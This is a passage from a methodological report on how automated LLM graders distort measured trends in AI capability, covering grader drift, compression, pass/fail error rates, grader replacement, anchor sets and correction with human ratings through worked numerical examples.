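| 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Fitted rate (points a year) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Bias trend (points a year) | | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average distance from human score | | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Someone who picked the grader closest to human scores would choose grader D, which has the smallest average error but underestimates the rate of progress by a fifth. Only grader A gives the correct rate, even though its average error is by far the largest.

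Rank correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put the models in the same order, doesn't help either. It is 1 for A, B and C, although C's rate is more than twice B's. It is still 0.97 for D, which gives the two newest models the same score. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real scores. When a language model scored occupations with four versions of a prompt, the rankings stayed similar but the absolute scale changed with the wording. In a trend study, a change of scale would alter the fitted rate if it widened or narrowed the gaps between models.

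The three-number formula doesn't fit D well because D makes no error until the models reach its limit. After that, its fitted rate becomes less accurate with each new model. If two more models follow at the same pace, with human scores of 6.5 and 7.0, D's rate falls to 0.5, while the rates from A, B and C stay the same.

### Why the scores can't settle it

Grader B's scores could also have come from a grader with no compression and a drift of −0.4 points a year. Model averages can't distinguish the two errors in this example because human scores rise exactly in step with release dates. But if models start to improve by 2 points a year, the compressing grader's scores will rise by 1.2 points a year and the drifting grader's by 1.6. Comparing good and bad answers from a single model can help separate the two errors, since the answers share a release date.

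Without human scores, researchers can't tell how much of a fitted rate comes from grader drift. Grader C's rate of 1.4 could mean a human rate of 1.0 plus a drift of 0.4, or a human rate of 1.4 and no drift. A larger panel or more answers wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same scores.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) proves a similar result for pairwise grading. In its model, the chance that a grader prefers an answer depends on the answer's quality plus a bonus for some feature, such as elaborate wording. If we raise the assumed quality of every elaborate answer and lower the assumed bonus by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every size of bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

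Statistical methods that claim to remove such a bonus therefore have to assume something about quality. The method Xu and colleagues examine assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. The method helped when the two were weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation passed a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. Like CARE's, this assumption fails if newer models write answers that are both better and more elaborate, and the correction can then remove real progress.

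Xu and colleagues show the grader the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so any difference in its verdicts must come from the wording. Researchers can use this method to estimate how much of the drift comes from length or formatting. They can't use it to estimate the whole effect of release date, because rewriting an old model's answer as a new model would have written it changes many things at once. They need human ratings to estimate the rest of the drift.

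### When the grade is pass or fail

Many graders return only a pass or a fail, and their errors are then of two kinds. The *true-positive rate* is the share of good answers that the grader passes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from a formula equivalent to this one:

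graded pass rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true pass rate

This formula has the same form as the one for scores, with the false-positive rate as the offset and the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates as the compression factor. Medical researchers use it too. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* discusses a test that detects 70% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. If 10% of people have the disease, the formula gives an apparent prevalence of 16%.

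Suppose that models' true pass rate rises from 20% to 80% over two years. A grader with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 reports

0.2 + 0.7 × 20% = 34% at the start, and 0.2 + 0.7 × 80% = 76% at the end

Suppose the share of good answers rises from 20% to 80% over two years, and the grader consistently passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. The measured pass rate rises by 42 percentage points instead of 60, or 21 a year instead of 30. The grader judges 82% of the answers correctly at the start and 88% at the end, but the measured slope is 30% too low. Accuracy understates the loss because it reflects a weighted average of the two error rates, while the slope shrinks by their sum. A grader that is wrong on 10% of both good and bad answers is 90% accurate but reduces the slope by 20%.

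With these error rates, the grader scores weak models too high and strong models too low. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of two thirds, or 75% in Lee and colleagues' example, where the false-positive rate is 0.3.

A perfect model would score only 90%, so the graded trend levels off below the top of the scale. Fitting a logistic curve doesn't correct this. The graded log-odds rise 66% as much as the true log-odds when the true pass rate goes from 20% to 80%, but only 45% as much when it goes from 80% to 95%. The graded series will therefore appear to slow down even if the true log-odds rise steadily.

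All of this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 50% and the grader's true-positive rate stays at 0.9, but its false-positive rate grows from 0.1 for the oldest model to 0.4 for the newest, perhaps because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. The graded pass rate then rises from 50% to 65%, even though the models haven't improved. If the true pass rate fell from 50% to 40%, the graded rate would still rise from 50% to 60%.

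A change in the grader's false-positive rate has a larger effect when more of the answers are bad. A 30-point increase adds 24 percentage points to the share of answers graded as good if 20% are actually good, and 6 points if 80% are. Trends on very hard tasks are therefore the most affected, because most answers still fail.

A nineteenth-century medical dataset shows how much changing error rates can matter. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* re-examines figures from Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who studied fatal infections after childbirth. He used deaths from all causes as a proxy for deaths from infection, and the death rate differed by 8.0 percentage points between the two periods compared. Correcting for plausible numbers of unrelated deaths gave results ranging from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. The correction made a marked difference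 only when the error rate differed between the periods, and nothing in his records suggests that it did.

Economists have a similar problem when people misreport whether they take part in a program. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) lets the false-positive and false-negative rates depend on each person's characteristics. A trend study could likewise let the grader's error rates depend on the model being graded or its release date.

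There is some evidence that a grader's error rates differ between models. Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts from language models could rank the models on Chatbot Arena differently from people's votes. If the error rates were the same for all models, a grader would rank them correctly, apart from chance. But chance could also explain a swap between models with similar win rates.

### Offsets and doubling times

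Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the slope of a straight-line fit, but it does change the doubling time. Suppose researchers count the valid objections in each model's critique of an argument, and the true averages are 2, 4 and 8 for models released a year apart, so the count doubles every year. A grader that also accepts two invalid objections in every critique would give averages of 4, 6 and 10, which take longer than a year to double.

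On the ordinary scale, the slope is 3 objections a year for both series. To find a doubling time, researchers fit a line to the logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, a rise of one unit is one doubling:

| Year | True count | Log₂ of true count | Graded count | Log₂ of graded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 3.32 |

The base-2 logarithm of the true count rises by 1 a year and that of the graded count by about 0.66, so the doubling time increases from 1 year to about 1.5 years. The graded count grows more slowly because the two extra objections double the oldest model's count but add only a quarter to the newest model's.

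The offset also makes progress appear to speed up. The graded count would take 1.7 years to double at the first year's pace and 1.4 years at the second year's. The offset would matter less for even more capable models, and the measured doubling time would approach one year. A grader that missed one objection in every critique would instead produce counts of 1, 3 and 7, which give a doubling time of about 0.7 years and an apparent slowdown.

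Compression does not change the fitted rate on this scale. If the true numbers of objections in successive years are 2, 4 and 8, a grader that finds 60% of them reports 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8, which still double every year. Researchers who report both a yearly gain and a doubling time therefore have to check for both errors.

Suppose researchers define each model's time horizon as the task length at which its graded success rate crosses 50%, then fit a doubling time to those horizons. If the grader has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the true success rate at that length is also 50%. Raising the false-positive rate to 0.2 lowers the true success rate at the reported horizon to 43%, so the reported horizon is too long. If the error rates and the steepness of the success curve are the same for all models, every horizon is too long by the same factor and the doubling time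 is still correct.

If the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.1 for old models to 0.2 for new ones, the new models' horizons will be overestimated, by an amount that depends on how steeply success falls with task length. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's earlier data, those horizons would be 1.8 times too long, which adds nearly one false doubling. With the much flatter slope in their own data, the horizons would be about 12 times too long, which adds three and a half false doublings. Their ratings came from people, so this concern applies to repeating such a study with an automated grader, not to their result.

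### Noise and bias

Graders also make random errors, such as giving the same answer a 6 on one pass and a 7 on the next. If these errors average zero for every model, they make the fitted rate less precise but don't push it up or down. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Occupational Income Scores* (2017) gives this as a standard result for an outcome measured with random error.

Random grading errors usually make the fitted rate only slightly less precise. In the earlier example, with five models over two years and 100 answers each, the standard error of the slope was 0.27 points a year. Random errors with a standard deviation of one point per answer would raise it to 0.28.

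Grading more answers doesn't remove the error caused by Grader C's drift. With 10,000 answers per model, an interval based only on the variation between answers would be very narrow and centered on 1.4, far from the true rate of 1.0. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of pass/fail grading. With 1,000 graded answers and no correction for the grader's errors, the 95% intervals almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few values where the errors canceled.

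Some grader errors vary randomly between models but are constant within each one. A grader may score one model's style too high and another's too low, without favoring new models over old ones. The effect of these errors on the slope shrinks with more models, but not with more answers per model. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, they alone give the five-model panel's slope a standard error of 0.19 points a year. In a panel this small, they could produce a sizable bias trend by chance.

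Random grader error doesn't always leave the slope unchanged. *Regression and Causality* (2020) lists a linear model among the conditions under which researchers can ignore random error in the outcome. Pass/fail grades don't meet this condition, because an error on a good answer can only turn a pass into a fail. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts completely at random, the slope shrinks by 20%. Random errors are also one-sided near the top of a rating scale, because an answer that deserves the top score can only score lower.

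A grader that hedges toward the middle of the scale when it is unsure can also compress the scores instead of adding noise to them. The paper on income scores describes the same kind of error, which occurs when researchers don't know a person's income and use the typical income for that person's occupation. High incomes then come out too low and low incomes too high.

Measurement noise flattens a fitted slope when it is in the explanatory variable, on the horizontal axis. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* used language-model scores of occupations to explain wages, and correcting for noise in the scores raised the estimated effect by 25%, from 0.080 to 0.100. In a trend study, the release dates are on the horizontal axis and the scores are on the vertical axis. Only errors in the dates would flatten the line in this way, so applying the correction to the scores would exaggerate progress.

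The usual measures of agreement between graders and people don't separate noise from bias. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates this with simulated scores from several people and several automated graders. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was below zero. It was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's constant tendency to score high or low. The low alpha was mainly caused by a constant offset, which doesn't change the slope of a straight line, yet it would lead most people to reject the graders.

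Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting a statistical model with separate terms for each grader's overall severity and for how it treats particular models. The second can show, for example, that a grader favors models from its own family. To study a trend, researchers can replace it with a term for how the gap between grader and human scores changes with release date. The framework treats scores from 1 to 10 as ordered categories on an unbounded hidden scale, so the new term measures drift on that scale. Researchers have to convert the drift to rubric points before subtracting it from a fitted rate.

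## Replacing the grader partway through a series

Grader drift can distort a trend even when one grader scores every answer. Researchers can also seldom keep the same grader for a series that runs for several years, and a new one may be harsher or more lenient from the start.

### Why graders change

A series may need a new grader because developers retire old models. Scale AI, which publishes model leaderboards, grades one of its conversation benchmarks with OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed closely with human annotators on 1,712 rubric decisions. OpenAI (2025) has since marked o4-mini as deprecated in its API, so Scale AI will probably have to replace it. Retirement can also interrupt a single study. *LLM Judges as Raters* used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade Portuguese essays, but the model became unavailable before it could grade the English ones.

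A developer can also update the model behind a name without telling anyone. Researchers often switch graders by choice, because a newer model agrees more closely with human graders or costs less.

Evaluators often introduce a new grader when they add new models to the panel, because one release can supply both. The old grader has then scored the older models and the new grader the newer ones, which is the worst arrangement for estimating a slope.

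### A false change of pace

Suppose the first grader in the five-model example matches the human scores, and a grader that scores 0.5 points lower replaces it starting with the third model.

| Release date (years) | Grader | Score if the grader had stayed | Score after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | Old | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | New | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | New | 5.5 | 5.0 |
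| 2 | New | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Fitted rate (points a year) | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Replacing the grader lowers the fitted rate by 30%, from 1.0 to 0.7, because a bias that affects only the later scores changes the slope of the fitted line. Either grader would have given a rate of 1.0 if it had scored all five models. A replacement 0.5 points more lenient than the first grader would have raised the rate to 1.3.

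The fitted rate also depends on when the grader is replaced. It falls to 0.8 if the harsher grader scores only the newest model, or every model except the oldest, and it falls furthest if the switch comes near the middle of the date range.

On a chart, the switch in graders looks like a six-month pause in progress followed by a return to the old pace. A real pause could look the same, so the chart alone can't show whether progress paused or the switch caused the pattern.

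### How far scores move

The essay audit gives the clearest measurements of these shifts. Its hypotheses and analysis plan were registered before the main data were collected. Twelve models from four providers each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points.

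Five pairs of graders were successive versions from the same developer, and the average score moved detectably in every pair.

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

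Newer versions were not consistently harsher or more lenient, even within the Sonnet line. The largest shift, equal to 1.33 points on a ten-point scale, would cut the fitted rate in the five-model example from 1.0 to 0.2 if it occurred at the third model.

The correlation with human scores, which ignores constant offsets, rose slightly across that shift, from 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6.

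A new version of a grader can also change more than its average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of open models on machine learning research proposals, using fixed model files to rule out hidden updates. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific rationale for each one. Its scores for computer code didn't collapse like this, so a test on code alone would have missed the fault.

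*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* examined graders' accuracy instead of their severity. Its eight main graders were four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, tested on four sets of answers that people had already judged. Only the step up from the smallest Qwen3 model produced a reliable gain, raising accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on one set of deliberately misleading pairs. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases.

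The graders also differed in how strongly they preferred padded answers. A measure of this bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Switching from the first kind of grader to the second would lower the scores of models that write long answers but not of those that write short ones. The study compared answers in pairs, however, so its results don't show how far an average rating would move.

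### Graders that age

An old grader may judge newer models' answers less well, so keeping it indefinitely isn't a safe alternative. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using graders given extra training in grading. They sorted answer-writing models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group, and trained graders on answers from one group or the other. Each test pair held a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, and a grader had to pick the correct one with the answers shown in both orders.

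Every grader trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. With one training method, the largest grader correctly judged 68.6% of the older models' answer pairs and 65.4% of the newer models', on mathematics questions it hadn't seen in training. But the same model without grading training also dropped, from 40.8% to 38.0%. Much of the decline may therefore come from the newer pairs being harder to judge.

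Retraining gives better evidence of ageing. A grader trained on the newer answers scored 69.7% on the newer pairs, 4.4 points above the grader with outdated training. On the older pairs it scored 66.3%, only 2.3 points below the grader trained for them. This is a reason to score the whole panel with an up-to-date grader instead of using a different grader for each generation. However, the questions all had known answers, and the effect was smaller on general-knowledge questions than on mathematics. A general-purpose model that grades essays without special training may age differently.

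### MultiChallenge changes its grader and its tasks

MultiChallenge, another Scale AI benchmark, tests whether models keep track of instructions and facts over a long conversation. Each task has a human-written yes-or-no question that defines success, and a language model answers it. Gupta and Siegel (2026) announced in *MultiChallenge Update* on 23 March 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had become the grader and that they had revised 54 tasks. The grader's agreement with human raters rose by more than 5 percentage points. They then reran the latest models, and Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 65.67.

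*GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* reports that the best score in April 2025, before the revision, was 51.9, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader and some of the tasks then changed, so the 13.8-point difference between this score and the later one is not a reliable measure of improvement.

Better agreement with people doesn't show which way the scores moved. Suppose the new grader's only change was to correct 5 percentage points' worth of its predecessor's errors. If those errors were all wrong passes, the correction lowered scores by 5 points, and the like-for-like gain was nearly 19 points. If they were all wrong fails, the gain was about 9. The task revisions add further uncertainty because tighter grading questions and fewer ambiguous cases can change a score even if, as Gupta and Siegel say, the benchmark's basic difficulty stayed the same.

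Gupta and Siegel didn't publish scores from both before and after the revision for any model, so outsiders can't join the two series. Models scored on the revised benchmark can still be compared with each other. For example, the same grader scored GPT-5 at 63.19 and GPT-5.1 at 63.41.

Scale AI could probably join the series if it kept the old answers. Both graders would score the old answers to the unchanged tasks, which would isolate the effect of the grader. Where only the yes-or-no question changed, the new grader could score the same answers using both versions of the question. The models would need to run again only on tasks where the conversation changed.

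### Noticing a silent change

Researchers who replace a grader on purpose know when the step occurred, but a developer may also change a grader without notice. To catch such changes, researchers can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed set of answers that the current grader scores again before every new batch. Because the answers are fixed, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader or its settings.

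In the essay audit, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point shift between the Opus versions, needed about 100. The number of anchor items should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would matter for the trend.

Checking repeatedly whether the grader has changed makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent checks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a common test, repeated after each new score, raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which the grader hadn't changed. Li's alternative adds up the evidence over time and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

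### Grading everything again

The most reliable fix is to have the new grader score every stored answer, old and new, in one shuffled batch. The fitted line then uses scores from a single grader, and the step caused by switching graders disappears. Keeping the old scores in the archive lets readers see how much the fitted rate changed for the models that both graders scored.

This is usually affordable. The essay audit used 110,571 grading calls and cost about $460, or 0.4 cents per call. At that price, grading 500 answers from each of 20 models would cost about $42. Research reports are longer than school essays and need longer replies from the grader, but even a hundred times the price would be small compared with the cost of human ratings.

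Regrading removes the step but not any trend in the new grader's bias. The rate can also change because the new grader is better at distinguishing good work from bad. Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones far more clearly than Gemma 3 did, so a steeper line after that switch could mean that the old grader understated the differences between proposals.

### Linking two graders

Sometimes researchers can't regrade every answer, because they have lost some or aren't allowed to send them to a new provider. They can then use an anchor set to convert one grader's scores to the other's scale.

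1. While the old grader still works, choose answers from models of all ages in the panel, covering the full range of quality.
2. Have both graders score every anchor, using the same rubric and settings.
3. Have each grader score the anchors a second time, to find out how much its scores vary by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the share of verdicts that ever changed on repetition differed about 40-fold between graders.
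4. Check that the new grader still uses the scale. Zhang and Yang suggest rejecting it if more than half of its scores fall on one value.
5. Calculate the average difference, new score minus old score, and subtract it from the new grader's scores.
6. Add the uncertainty of that difference to the uncertainty of the fitted rate.

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. In the essay audit, that standard deviation was between 47 and 104 points, or about 0.5 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale. The standard error on that ten-point scale is 0.11 to 0.23 with 20 anchors and 0.05 to 0.10 with 100.

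If the switch happens at the third of the five models, each point of error in the link changes the slope by 0.6 points a year. With one hundred anchors, the link therefore adds an uncertainty of only 0.03 to 0.06 points a year, far less than the 0.27 from scatter between models and between answers in the earlier example. This assumes that the anchors are independent. If the graders differ mainly in how they treat particular models, a hundred anchors from three models will provide less information than a hundred independent ones.

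Anchors with human scores remain useful after the old grader is no longer available, because each grader can be compared with people separately. In the essay audit, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have produced a false decline of 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false change to 0.1 points on average and kept it within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. People's standards can also change over the years, so keeping the original human scores is safer than collecting new ones for each grader.

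If the two graders' scores can't be linked, researchers can fit one slope with a separate starting level for each grader. In the five-model example, this gives the correct rate of 1.0, but the standard error doubles because the fit no longer uses the difference between the two groups of models. The fit also can't separate a real jump in capability at the changeover from a difference between the graders.

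### When a constant shift is enough

Subtracting one number works if the graders differ by the same amount on weak and strong answers, and on old and new ones. Otherwise, the graders' average scores on the anchors can match exactly after the subtraction, and the fitted rate can still be wrong.

Suppose the old grader matches the human scores, and the new one follows this rule:

new score = 0.5 + 0.8 × old score

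The anchors come only from the two oldest models, and their average score is 4.25. The new grader gives them an average of 3.9, so the researchers add 0.35 to all its later scores. The newest three models should score 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0 but end up with 4.85, 5.25 and 5.65, and the fitted rate is 0.81. Fitting a line to the anchor scores, instead of adding a constant, would recover the rule and the correct rate.

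Fitting that line requires anchors that vary widely in quality. When Zhang and Yang fitted one to 24 anchors, it failed badly for Gemma, partly because the old version had scored all the anchors within two points of each other. Even with 80 proposals drawn at random from a larger pool, the line missed at least a third of Gemma's average shift in 77% of attempts.

The Gemma example also shows why a small average difference between graders is weak evidence that nothing important changed. If the anchors contained equal numbers of weak, middling and strong proposals, the differences would nearly cancel and average less than 0.1 standard deviations, even though the gap between weak and strong proposals grew by 1.2. Researchers should therefore plot the difference between graders against both answer quality and release date before choosing a link.

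Zhang and Yang also found that no single line could predict how individual proposals' scores would change. This matters more for picking the best proposals than for measuring a trend, because a trend depends on each model's average score. The errors could still distort the trend if they tend to favor newer models.

### When the anchors are too old

Anchors chosen at the start of a series gradually stop resembling the answers that new models write. Strong new answers may score above every anchor, in which case the link has to extrapolate. New answers may also have features that the anchors lack. If the old grader rewarded padding and the new one doesn't, the two could agree perfectly on short anchors and still differ by half a point on a newer model's long answers.

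In Zhang and Yang's tests, results on the anchors often didn't match those on a larger pool of proposals. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Part of each gap may come from the units, because they calculated the standard deviation separately for each set.

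Another weakness of public anchors is that a newer grader may have seen them in training. The newer Qwen version could identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one, and the scores of recognized proposals shifted more than those of the rest. The recognized proposals were also older and better, so recognition may not have caused the larger shift, but keeping the anchors private takes no extra effort.

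Researchers can keep the set of anchor answers current by adding answers from each new generation of models and having the outgoing grader score them before it becomes unavailable. They should also keep the original anchors and the first grader's scores for them, so that they can link every later grader directly to the first. If each replacement uses entirely new anchors, the links form a chain and their errors accumulate. After four replacements, if the links are equally precise and their errors are independent, the standard error of the link between the first grader and the last is twice that of a single link.

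## Collecting human ratings and correcting the trend

Regrading every answer with one grader removes the jumps in score caused by switching graders, but not the drift in that grader's bias from older models to newer ones. Researchers can measure this drift only with human ratings. To correct a trend, they need a calibration set that spans the oldest models to the newest, so they can see how the gap between grader and human scores changes.

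### Choosing the answers and the raters

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 hours of experts' time to evaluate six models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. They removed the models' names, shuffled the answers to each question and had two experts from the relevant field evaluate each one. The experts scored five qualities, such as reasoning and communication, from 1 to 5. They also checked each answer against 5 to 10 requirements written for that question, and ranked the six answers by preference.

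A trend study can use most of this procedure, but it needs answers from every period in the panel. Researchers should draw them at random from each model's graded answers. If they picked only answers on which two graders disagreed, the average gap between the grader's scores and people's scores would describe only those difficult cases. Each period should also include several model families. If all the old answers came from one developer and all the new ones from another, the grader's preference for the second developer's style would look exactly like drift.

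People should also rate old and new models' answers to the same tasks. If the grader scores a task a point too high whichever model answered it, that error then cancels out.

As with the grader, researchers should mix old and new answers at random in one session and hide model names and release dates. Each rater should also get a similar mix of old and new answers. If one rater is half a point more lenient than the others and scores all the answers from the two newest of the five models, the human slope rises by 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3 points a year, and a perfect grader appears to have a bias trend of −0.3.

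After reading a strong new answer, a rater might judge the next old answer more harshly by contrast. If the answers are shown in random order, old and new ones follow strong answers equally often, so this would hardly change the slope. The effect may also be small, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found no sign in the Chatbot Arena votes that voters became harsher right after seeing a stronger model.

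At least two people should rate each answer, or a good share of the answers, so that researchers can report how well they agree. In *EuroExec*, the correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was only 0.29 for the five qualities and 0.52 for the list of requirements. Averaging over many answers removed much of this noise, and 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level.

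### Adjusting a pass rate for known errors

When the grader returns a pass or a fail, researchers can use the calibration set to estimate its true-positive and false-positive rates, then reverse the formula for the graded pass rate. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which medical researchers have used since the 1970s:

corrected pass rate = (graded pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

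In the earlier example, a grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 turned true pass rates of 20% and 80% into 34% and 76%. The formula gives (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 20% and (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%, so the fitted rate rises from 21 percentage points a year to the true rate of 30.

The estimated error rates are uncertain, and dividing by 0.7 magnifies that uncertainty. Let p be the graded pass rate from n answers, θ the corrected pass rate, and T and F the true-positive and false-positive rates, estimated from m₁ good and m₀ bad answers. The standard error is then approximately

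√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)

Grading more answers shrinks only the first term. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, ten good and ten bad calibration answers give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, or a 95% interval of ±22 points. Having people judge 20 random answers without the grader would also give a standard error of about 11 points, so the grader adds no precision here.

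Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. None of the seven they tested on Chatbot Arena would have given a more precise win rate than human votes alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a grader equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to be more precise than human verdicts alone.

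The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the calibration answers as on the answers to be corrected. If researchers estimate one pair of error rates for the whole panel, those rates must hold for every model. When error rates differ between models, the correction can increase the error in the trend. In the earlier example with no real progress, the true pass rate stayed at 50%, but the graded pass rate rose from 50% to 65% because the false-positive rate grew from 0.1 to 0.4. A pooled calibration set with equal numbers of bad answers from both models gives a false-positive rate of 0.25. The corrected pass rates are then 38% and 62%, so the correction increases the false rise from 15 points to 23.

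*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a calibration may fit one model better than another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that error rates do vary in this way. It reports that graders pass wrong answers that match their own mistakes. They overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrate more accurate ones. If newer models are more accurate, this flattens the trend. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and grader separately. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates within groups, such as short and long answers, and researchers could also group answers by the model's release period.

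### Adding back the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the average directly, without estimating error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the error-rate correction for pass/fail grades, but the same formula works for ratings:

corrected average = grader's average over all answers + average of (human score − grader score) over the calibration answers

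Suppose a grader gives a model's 500 answers an average of 6.8. On the 20 answers that people also rated, the grader's average is 7.1 and the human average is 6.2, a difference of 0.9. The corrected average for all 500 answers is 6.8 − 0.9 = 5.9. This is lower than the human average of 6.2 because, judging by the grader's scores, the 20 answers were slightly better than the model's usual work.

A tuned version controls how much weight the grader gets:

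corrected average = human average + λ × (grader's average over all answers − grader's average over the calibration answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 6.2 − 0.15 = 6.05. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and a well-chosen one gives the narrowest interval. For the pass/fail model with a true rate of 50%, 20 ratings and a good choice of λ give an interval of about ±16 points, compared with ±22 from the error-rate correction.

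To correct a trend, researchers have to calculate the difference separately for each model, because shifting every model's score by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. The next table shows the measured rise in pass rate, in percentage points, for the two earlier pass/fail examples.

| Method | Real rise of 60 points, constant error rates | No real rise, growing false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
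| No correction | 42 | 15 |
| Average difference, pooled over models | 42 | 15 |
| Error rates, pooled over models | 60 | 23 |
| Either correction, for each model separately | 60 | 0 |

*EuroExec* shows why one pooled difference isn't enough. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the same answers as the experts. Averaged over the six models, both the experts and the grader gave 3.65 out of 5, so the pooled difference is practically zero. But the experts' average scores ranged from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Fable 5, while the grader's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. The grader stretched the gap between the weakest and strongest models from 1.10 points to 1.82, the opposite of compression. If the same stretching happened between old and new models, the fitted rate would be about 65% too high.

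The usual check on a grader, whether its rankings agree with experts' rankings, would have missed this. DeepSeek's rankings of the answers agreed better with an individual expert's (a rank correlation of 0.48 for the rubric scores) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.35). This may be because the grader was more consistent than a single expert. Arnal and colleagues attribute it to the grader's more spread-out scores, but that is less likely because stretching scores doesn't change their order.

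Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction and Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference, mainly because they make different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the graded set, while the error-rate correction isn't. Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the calibration answers are a random sample of the graded ones. Researchers planning a trend study can draw such a sample for each model, so prediction-powered inference, which corrects each model's average difference, is the safer choice. The error-rate correction is more useful when people have rated only some of the models and the researchers have good reason to think the grader's error rates are the same for the others.

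After correcting every model's score, researchers fit the line again. If λ is 1, the new rate equals the grader's fitted rate minus the bias trend in the calibration set.

### A regression with a release-date term

Correcting each model separately works badly when people have rated only a few answers from each. A regression can estimate the pattern across the whole panel instead. With a release-date term added, the one that Dubois and colleagues recommend could be

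hidden score = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × date + b₃ × grader × date + model effect + grader × model's own bias

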